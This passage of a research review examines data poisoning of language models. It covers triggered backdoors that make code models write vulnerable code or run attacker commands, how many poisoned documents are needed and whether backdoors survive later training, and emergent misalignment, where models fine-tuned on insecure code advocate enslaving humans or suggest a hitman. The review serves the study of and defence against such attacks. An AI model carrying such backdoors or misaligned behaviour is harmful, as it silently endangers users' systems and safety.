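It is also unclear how precisely the models learned the trigger. The prompts without the trigger contained unformatted code, so the results don't show how the models would respond to code formatted in another style, such as Black. When the researchers changed one of Yapf's settings, the success rate for CWE-20 in a smaller model fell only from about 97% to 91%. That is a poor result by the strict measure of near-trigger accuracy, but it may help the attacker, because programmers who customise Yapf would still set off the backdoor.

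Two other models gave similar results overall. With the trigger, poisoned versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote vulnerable code for 72% to 95% of prompts, depending on the weakness. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the range was 28% to 83%. The paper's published figures show higher success rates for Llama on all five weaknesses, so they don't support the claim in its text that Llama was harder to poison because of its safety training.

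Asking for secure code didn't help either. When the researchers added instructions such as a request to validate all inputs, the success rate for CWE-20 stayed at 94.9%. The other four rates moved by less than half a percentage point.

### The cost in general performance

In the abstract, Tran and colleagues say that pass@1 on two ordinary coding benchmarks drops by less than 5%. The introduction says less than 6%, and the results section gives an average drop of 5.4%. None of these claims matches the scores they publish for the main model:

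| Model | HumanEval | Change | MBPP | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85.4 | | 90.5 | |
| Poisoned for CWE-20 | 80.0 | −5.4 | 83.6 | −6.9 |
| Poisoned for CWE-22 | 80.5 | −4.9 | 84.4 | −6.1 |
| Poisoned for CWE-78 | 79.9 | −5.5 | 80.7 | −9.8 |
| Poisoned for CWE-79 | 82.9 | −2.5 | 83.9 | −6.6 |
| Poisoned for CWE-89 | 73.8 | −11.6 | 82.0 | −8.5 |

The average loss is 6.0 percentage points on HumanEval and 7.6 on MBPP. Only two of the ten losses are below 5 points. The model poisoned for SQL injection had the largest loss, 11.6 points on HumanEval, which is about 19 of the benchmark's 164 problems. It also had the weakest backdoor.

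The drop in HumanEval score probably comes from the fine-tuning as a whole rather than directly from the insecure code. HumanEval consists mostly of short puzzles about numbers, lists and text, which offer few chances to write a vulnerable database query. Before adding any poison, the researchers trained each model on about 100,000 ordinary programs to teach it to recognise formatting styles. The poisoned data then came in a fixed template with its own way of presenting answers. Either step could have made the model worse at puzzles.

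Tran and colleagues compare the poisoned models only with the original, so it is unknown whether the poison caused the loss of 6 or 7 points. A control model put through the same two rounds of training, with secure code in place of the vulnerable code, would help to answer this. If it also lost 6 or 7 points, the poison would not be the cause.

### A large dose

*Poison with Style* used a large amount of poisoned data, so it isn't evidence that a small amount can produce this kind of backdoor. The poisoned training sets ranged from 13,638 examples for SQL injection to 32,706 for cross-site scripting, and about half the examples in each set paired the trigger with vulnerable code. Nobody could slip data in that proportion into someone else's training set. The attacker in this scenario controls all of the fine-tuning and only has to persuade people to download the resulting model.

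In a side experiment closer to ordinary data poisoning, the researchers trained a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, on the poisoned sets mixed with the 100,000 ordinary programs. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, examples with the trigger and vulnerable code made up roughly 8% to 12% of the mixture. The resulting models wrote vulnerable code no more often than the original, with or without the trigger.

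The poisoning may have failed because clean examples diluted the trigger's effect. A fifth of the ordinary programs were in Yapf's style, so the clean data contained about 20,000 examples that paired the trigger with normal code. A rarer trigger would have appeared in fewer clean examples. Something may also have gone wrong with the training or the test, since most of the reported rates match the original model's to the last digit, which would be odd after any effective fine-tuning.

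### The Semgrep demonstration

An experiment reported in July 2026 used much less poisoned data. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. According to Digital Trends, citing The Register, she first taught the model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when the user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

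Digital Trends reports that the model "reliably" produced the flaw, but gives no failure rate or number of test prompts. The number of prompts matters because a small test leaves the true rate uncertain. If the flaw appeared in 20 out of 20 attempts, the true rate could still be as low as about 86% at the usual 95% confidence level, and if it appeared in five out of five, the rate could be as low as 55%.

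The count of ten poisoned examples also doesn't give the poison rate. If those ten examples were the whole fine-tuning set, the rate was 100%, and the result is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker hid ten examples among thousands of clean ones. The article mentions no control model and no test of the model's general coding ability. It reports that larger models were easier to compromise but gives no figures for any of them.

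The demonstration shows that the attack is cheap for someone who already controls the fine-tuning. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* quotes Paxton-Fear's conclusion that performance tests and promises of secure code probably aren't enough reason to trust a fine-tuned model from the internet.

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models with different designs. He gave each a backdoor that inserts malicious code only when the model works on particular codebases, and says the models otherwise behaved normally. Similar results across five designs make it less likely that Paxton-Fear's result depended on a quirk of one model. But Mada's report of normal behaviour is an impression from a demonstration, and the scores in *Poison with Style* show that a claim of unchanged performance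 can easily hide a loss of several points.

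## How much poisoned data each kind of harm needs

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model can use as much poisoned data as the attack needs, but one who plants pages on the web has to get them into someone else's dataset. For the second attacker, it matters whether the amount needed grows with the dataset. An attack that needs a poison rate of 0.1% takes a billion poisoned tokens in a dataset of a trillion, while an attack that needs a few hundred documents at any dataset size takes little work even when the dataset is large.

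General degradation depends on the poison rate. For backdoors, the best evidence so far is that the poison count matters much more.

### 250 documents at every size

That evidence comes mainly from 72 language models that Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently, which comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data, which makes eight combinations of model and dataset size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number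 of documents.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the language model assigned to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

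The researchers had each poisoned model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse beyond that point. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

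The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model, but the backdoor was not much weaker.

The experiment tested only three doses, so it can't rule out that the minimum rises somewhat with model size, say from 120 documents to 240. The course of training is better evidence, because models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500. An average rise in perplexity doesn't show what share of outputs turned to gibberish, so these results aren't directly comparable with an attack success rate.

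### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues used the harmless backdoor that switches a model from English to German to test more directly whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters more. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

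They also took three checkpoints of the same model, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three switched to German reliably after four poisoned batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect.

Four such batches hold about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The researchers found that a model needed more poisoned examples when more of them shared a batch. Training updates the parameters once per batch, so examples in the same batch share one update. The researchers hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps (successive updates) on poisoned data, but they leave the test to others. If an attacker's few hundred documents are spread across a huge dataset, most of them probably fall in separate batches, so the number of documents nearly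 equals the number of updates on poisoned data.

The German experiments also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. A model that switched to German after any odd Latin-sounding phrase could have a perfect attack success rate and clean accuracy on ordinary text, but its near-trigger accuracy would be low, and a tester might set off the backdoor by accident.

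In the runs with fully poisoned batches, clean accuracy stayed the same but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. When clean training resumed, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly while the backdoor faded slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker whose poison enters early in training, because the later clean data makes the backdoor harder to detect.

### Fine-tuning needs fewer examples

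In fine-tuning, a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the poison count still largely determined the result. They summarised the results with a fitted formula:

ASR ≈ 0.86 · D^(−(0.86^b))

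D is the size of the dataset and b is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested, so this one isn't a safe guide to much larger datasets.

The number needed also depends on how the model is trained. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, again with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When the researchers reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from the highest setting they tried to the lowest, the number rose from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" as the dataset grows, but it can differ between models and training methods.

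### Why the count can matter more than the rate

The trigger's absence from clean text could explain most of these results. If a trigger never occurs there, m, the number of good examples in the formula n / (n + m), stays at zero however much clean data the developer adds. Training on that data therefore does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

The Llama experiment shows only the effect of adding harmless requests, not of adding clean data in general. The researchers always matched the number of harmful requests with a refusal to the number of poisoned examples, so they never added more of the clean data most similar to the poisoned examples without also adding poison. If clean data often contained the trigger, more of it should weaken the attack. This may have happened in the side experiment of *Poison with Style*, where many ordinary programs shared the trigger's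 formatting.

By the same reasoning, the number of poisoned examples needed to make a model write insecure code without a trigger should rise with the number of secure programs for the targeted task. A larger dataset normally contains more of these secure programs, so m grows. To keep half the examples of that task insecure, the attacker would have to add one insecure program for every secure one. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction in pretraining.

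The explanation is incomplete, because clean training weakens backdoors even when it never includes the trigger. All of a model's behaviours share the same parameters, so updates made for other reasons can gradually weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour it activates.

### General degradation follows the rate

Clean data contains plenty of evidence about ordinary tasks, so it does dilute general degradation. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design, number of training tokens and schedule, and compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed a power law:

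(perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C · e^a

In this formula, e is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. The poisoned documents resembled those of Souly and colleagues, with gibberish or a change of language after a trigger, but made up a larger share of the data. The same kind of document can therefore implant a backdoor at a very low poison rate and measurably degrade the model's general performance at a higher one.

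The smooth approximation used earlier for the extra clean loss gives an exponent a of 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues found exponents that weren't whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. The exponent started near 1 in both smaller and larger models. During training, it rose in the larger models but fell in the smaller ones, so reducing the poison rate in smaller models helped less than the approximation predicts.

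They suggest this happens because the clean loss is almost flat in some directions, so training settles those parameters slowly and a little poison can move them a long way. They say the connection to real language models rests on modelling assumptions. A simpler effect may also contribute. When the number of training tokens is fixed, poison displaces clean text, and the harm from losing that text is roughly proportional to the poison rate.

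Suppose an attacker uses 250 poisoned documents while the clean data grows from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. If C doesn't change, the general damage shrinks about 22-fold with an exponent of 1 and about 470-fold with an exponent of 2. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor stayed about as strong over the same range.

### A control that scored lower than the poisoned model

Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to show any general degradation at such low poisoning rates. The original Pythia model and a version with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of each other on eight benchmarks.

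The fine-tuned Llama model changed much more. Souly and colleagues tested one version whose 1,000 training examples included 100 poisoned ones, and compared it with both the original and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison. These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and one on everyday physical reasoning (PIQA):

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
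| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA | 76 | 58 | 69 |

The poisoned model lost 7 to 30 points compared with the original, but the model fine-tuned without poison lost 18 to 45. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original therefore does not show that the poison caused the loss. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the answer format, since the fine-tuning data had no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to answer with a letter. They suggest that the poisoned model did better than the one without poison because its training data was more varied.

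Each score comes from only 100 questions and one model, so chance could account for much of the gap on ARC-Challenge and PIQA. If the researchers followed their usual recipe, the unpoisoned dataset also lacked the refusals that accompanied the poison, which would make it an imperfect control. The original model refused 6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while the model fine-tuned without poison refused 29% and the one fine-tuned with poison refused 39%.

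### What later training removes

An attacker who poisons web data needs the effect to survive the training that follows. Souly and colleagues poisoned models to switch to German, then gave them at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. The backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

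Targeted fine-tuning was much more effective. The researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and its attack success rate dropped to almost zero. This was an easy case for the defence, because the new examples directly contradicted the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would have no reason to choose them.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied Poison Fountain, had already tested more ordinary later training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers, and on comparisons between better and worse answers.

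Three of the four effects survived. When given the relevant trigger, the models still produced gibberish or repeated private text from their prompts. They also still favoured chosen products or false factual claims, without needing a trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably increase unsafe answers, although the trigger often made the output incoherent.

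The gibberish backdoor survived at rates down to 0.001%, or one million poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model size, so their results can't show whether the effect depends on the amount of poisoned data or on its share of the total. Still, one million tokens is close to the amount used by Souly and colleagues, who succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with about 168,000.

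More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models' pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloaded and ran a script the attacker chose. The researchers counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

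At a poison rate of 0.1%, their 4-billion-parameter model did so for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, but for only 10.5% when it was a rare string. Allowing 32 attempts per prompt raises both figures. A success rate of 92.7% could correspond to as little as 8% for a single attempt.

With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked for 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish, though the amounts are similar by token count. The studies differ in the behaviour, the documents and the later training, so it isn't clear which of these made the attack weaker. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as evidence that such backdoors survive later fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues don't claim this.

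### Larger models

Larger models may learn a backdoor from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data they train on. Souly and colleagues partly separated these two effects by halving and doubling the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed.

Hu and colleagues tested models of different sizes on the same dataset. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes a similar trend in fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified targeted inputs more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model.

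*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, but in the Gemma 2 series they probably learned it more slowly.

Bowen and colleagues used one of their datasets to train models to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and to add a cross-site scripting flaw when it gave 2025. They call the evidence that larger models learned this backdoor faster suggestive but inconclusive. Every dataset was the same size, so the number and proportion of poisoned examples rose together. The models saw each example five times, so 100 poisoned examples meant 500 exposures.

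General degradation may behave differently. According to Bowen and colleagues, a second experiment in the 2023 study used poison to lower performance on other tasks. It tested only three models from one family, and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the two smaller ones.

### Doses compared

These pretraining experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and targeted simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, a fixed command or a preference. None of them tested insecure code, which may need a different amount of poisoned data because the model has to learn to add a suitable flaw to each new program, which is more than a fixed response.

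The table compares the main results, though their effects are in different units. I calculated some of the counts and rates from dataset sizes.

| Study | Harm | Training stage | Poison count | Poison rate | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiao and colleagues | General degradation of Java code | Fine-tuning | 1,000 functions | 1% | No clear drop below the untuned model |
| Xiao and colleagues | General degradation of Java code | Fine-tuning | 10,000 functions | 10% | pass@1 of 0.20, against 0.38 for the clean-tuned control |
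| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 100 documents | 0.000065%–0.0014% | Attack failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016%–0.0035% | Attack worked at every model size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining, then clean fine-tuning | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Backdoor survived |
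| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a trigger | Pretraining, then clean agent training | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command after a trigger | Pretraining, then clean agent training | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts, depending on the trigger |
| Souly and colleagues | German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50–90 examples | 0.05%–9% | Success rate above 80% |
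| Cotroneo and colleagues | Insecure code without a trigger | Fine-tuning | 20 examples | 2.9% | 6%–41% of targeted prompts |
| Tran and colleagues | Insecure code after a trigger | Fine-tuning | About 7,000–16,000 examples | About 50% | 67%–95% of prompts with the trigger |

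## When one kind of harm brings the other

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o only on vulnerable programs. The model then wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband.

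The researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with human values or its developer's intentions, and "emergent" refers to behaviour that appears only in larger or more capable models. The researchers first reported the effect in a preprint in February 2025, then in a *Nature* article in January 2026.

The training set had 6,000 coding requests, none of which mentioned security. Each came with a program that contained a vulnerability and no comment or warning, so the poison rate was 100%. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests that were not in the training set, while the original model rarely did.

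To measure broader conduct, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and again for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect.

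These rates depend heavily on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

### The controls and the trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests. These models didn't become misaligned in this way, so neither the requests nor fine-tuning in general can explain the effect. A second control, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but didn't show the same broad misconduct. The insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

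In the third control, the programs were just as insecure, but the user in each example asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on these examples also behaved normally on the standard questions. In the original dataset, by contrast, the assistant gives insecure code to someone who asked for help and doesn't mention the danger. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code.

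The researchers also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger. The *Nature* article gives no rates for this result.

### Neither lost ability nor insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a third outcome, separate from general degradation and the targeted security failure. A model can give violent advice in fluent prose and still write working programs, so a coding benchmark and a static analyser would not detect the change. Nor would the spillover rate if it counted only insecure code on non-targeted requests.

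*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives no scores on general or coding benchmarks, so it is unclear how much general ability the misaligned models lost. The closest measure is accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. The misaligned models scored 47.4%, lower than the original model. But a model that can no longer produce the right answer gets the same score as one that can but gives a false answer, so the drop doesn't show which harm occurred.

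Discarding incoherent answers helps to measure the two kinds of harm separately, since gibberish then doesn't count as misconduct, but the two can still occur together. Betley and colleagues mention a follow-up in which other researchers fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers written by people (most such experiments use answers written by a language model). The model became broadly misaligned, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence.

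### Possible explanations

One explanation is that many kinds of harmful behaviour share the same internal patterns of activity. If training on insecure code strengthens one of these patterns, the model's behaviour will also change on other tasks. *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, a 2025 study that Betley and colleagues discuss, identified a "toxic persona" pattern that became stronger after training on insecure code and was then active on prompts unrelated to coding. Other researchers have reduced the misalignment by suppressing similar patterns, which is better evidence that the patterns cause it than the correlation alone.

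This is compatible with the explanation based on intent. When a teacher asks for a flawed program, providing one is no evidence that the assistant is malicious, so training on that example is less likely to strengthen malicious behaviour. Betley and colleagues add that inferring intent from examples takes fairly advanced reasoning, which could be why weaker models show little of the effect.

The effect doesn't seem to require safety training. Betley and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that had only been pretrained. After fine-tuning, the model answered every question with code, so they had to embed the questions in a web-programming task. That makes the exact rates hard to interpret, because a line of malicious code can count both as the trained behaviour and as misalignment.

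*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment and suggests that part of the behaviour comes from superficial properties of the training data. Training on a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this apparent cure came from a difference in response length. When the lengths were made comparable, further training could move models into and out of misalignment several times.

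### How reliably the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger replication. They trained separate versions of GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, then had each version complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do if betrayed. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They measured the difference in scores between the insecure-code and secure-code versions, which excludes damage that any fine-tuning on code might do.

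GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both training runs, the first by 3.1 and 4.4 points and the second by 1.0 and 1.2. Three others showed a significant effect in one of two runs. Across all 13 models, the effect tended to be larger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67).

Size alone can't explain the results. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 without instruction training is just as large, but it showed a significant effect in only one run. The training data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but a misalignment rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Insecure code appears to be a fairly weak cause of broad misconduct in models of that size.

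### Stopping the training early

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models learned to write insecure code before they showed emergent misalignment. The researchers looked for the last saved version of each model that was not significantly more misaligned than a control trained on secure code. In the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, these versions had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. The researchers conclude that developers can avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner.

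Betley and colleagues had doubted this. Their Qwen models also began to learn the task first, but kept improving at it after misalignment had set in. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model stopped early will usually have a higher loss. The dispute is about how much task performance a developer has to give up by stopping early.

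However, stopping training early doesn't help much against poisoned code. The task in these experiments is writing insecure code, so a model that keeps 93% of its performance on that task loses the broad misconduct but still has nearly all of the targeted failure.

Researchers have found other ways to separate the two. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work that avoided broad misalignment by adding a KL-divergence term to the training loss. This term measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Normal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model's code is safe.

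### Mixing in ordinary data

Real training data would rarely consist entirely of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, mixed the insecure programs with helpful, harmless chat in different proportions. On the eight standard questions, misalignment almost disappeared, staying below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 even when 90% of the examples were insecure code.

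The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. The effect still appeared when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples didn't remove it.

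The formatting instruction works as a trigger, although nobody designed it as one. It meets the earlier test for triggers because removing it doesn't change what the user is asking for. A developer who accidentally collected some insecure code could therefore end up with a model with something close to a backdoor.

The same experiments weaken the explanation based on intent. When Dubiński and colleagues retested models trained on insecure code for teaching, GPT-4.1 was significantly misaligned if the questions also mentioned an educational purpose. At least in that model, the innocent explanation in the training data had made the misconduct depend on such a mention, rather than preventing it.

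The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model's behaviour can change without a measurable loss of ability, though TruthfulQA tests only a small part of that ability.

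### Does poor training data make code less secure?

The reverse question is whether data that makes a model generally worse also makes its code less secure. It might, because secure code takes extra steps, such as checking every input, that a weaker model could leave out. But a weaker model may also write more programs that don't run, and those give an attacker little to exploit.

The largest relevant experiment is in *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions from public code and checked them with Semgrep, a static analyser, using 686 rules. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the functions for at least one problem and found syntax errors in another 0.8%. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on all the functions and another on only the clean ones, then had both write the same 551,641 functions.

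| | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 on HumanEval | 39% | 51% | 50% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.5% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Functions with a flagged problem | 7.1% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| All flagged problems | 62,715 | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems | about 5,150 | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |

In this model, ability and security changed largely independently. Cleaning the data cut security problems by about 45% and all other problems by about 71%, with no significant change in pass@1. Fine-tuning on the full data raised pass@1 by 12 percentage points and left the number of security problems almost unchanged. The last row is calculated from the published totals and the share of each type of problem.

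The smaller drop in security problems may be due to pretraining. The model had already learned from 2 trillion tokens, most of them code, and removing insecure examples from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove what it learned before.

The experiment still doesn't show that generally poor data makes code less secure, because the cleaning removed insecure functions as well as careless ones. About a fifth of the flagged functions had security problems, while many of the others had faults such as not specifying a file's encoding or containing useless code. Removing the insecure functions could account for the entire improvement in security.

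Improta and colleagues used Semgrep to clean the data and also to evaluate the output, much as *Poison with Style* used CodeQL for both. They checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and found that 97.75% were correct. That check doesn't show how many flaws Semgrep missed in the data or the output.

Other evidence is thin. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, one on about 114,000 Python functions and the other on the 94% that passed a security check. They tested both with only five prompts, and most of the resulting programs were too broken to judge their security. On a database task, the copy trained on all the functions built its query by joining strings, while the other copy used placeholders. But the query with placeholders repeated the same condition many times, and neither program worked without corrections. Xia and Alalfi call this weak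 evidence.

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. Ten of them linked vulnerable training code to insecure output, but several of these only audited datasets or compared models' outputs. One of the controlled experiments involved a deliberate backdoor in a model that designs hardware. The review also describes a study in which training on hand-checked pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs produced more secure and more correct code than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. This is good evidence for using carefully checked data, but again the data was about security.

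*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) examines bugs in general. The code models it tested reproduced known bugs more often than the fixes, although their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall. The tendency was stronger when the data contained only the buggy version. If the same is true of vulnerabilities, the share of insecure examples in the data would underestimate how often a model writes insecure code.

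None of these studies lowered the general quality of the training data while keeping its security the same. FunPoison's altered code would suit such an experiment, because it reduced a model's pass@1 without adding any CodeQL warnings. Until someone measures how secure the code from such a model is, it is unknown whether general degradation also makes a model write insecure code.

### What an evaluation has to include

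Researchers who poison a model with insecure code should test its general behaviour as well as its performance and the security of its code. They should ask the behaviour questions both in plain form and in a form that resembles the poisoned examples, including the trigger if there is one. They should also ask the same questions of a control model fine-tuned on clean data.

Conduct scores are less certain than the results of functional tests. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 completions, their agreement was only moderate (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A small difference in scores between a poisoned model and its control could therefore depend on which language model does the scoring.

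Researchers who study general degradation should also test the security of the degraded model's code. They need to report both how many programs work and how many are vulnerable. Otherwise, a model could appear more secure simply because it can no longer write a database query.

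## Measuring the loss of general performance

For several of the attacks described so far, researchers claimed that the poisoned model otherwise worked as well as before. The reliability of these claims depends on what the researchers measured and how small a loss they could have detected.

### Perplexity and question sets

Perplexity is the measure of general performance that takes the least compute. It uses every token of a test text, so it can reveal losses too small to show in a benchmark score. It also works on a pretrained model that can't yet follow instructions, so Souly and colleagues could measure their gibberish backdoor during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first.

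A small rise in perplexity is hard to interpret. If it goes from 10.0 to 10.1, the model may have become very slightly worse at everything. Or the whole increase may come from 1% of the tokens, in which case the probability the model gives to the right tokens there has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning are closer to what users care about, since they count correct answers. But the count depends on how the evaluator extracts the answer from the model's output. In an extreme example from *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the extraction rule raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's output was identical.

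Fine-tuning easily changes how a model formats its answers, so an apparent loss of knowledge may be partly a change of format. The fine-tuned Llama models that often failed to answer with a letter are an example. Reading a sample of the failed answers is a simple way to check for this.

### Calculating pass@k

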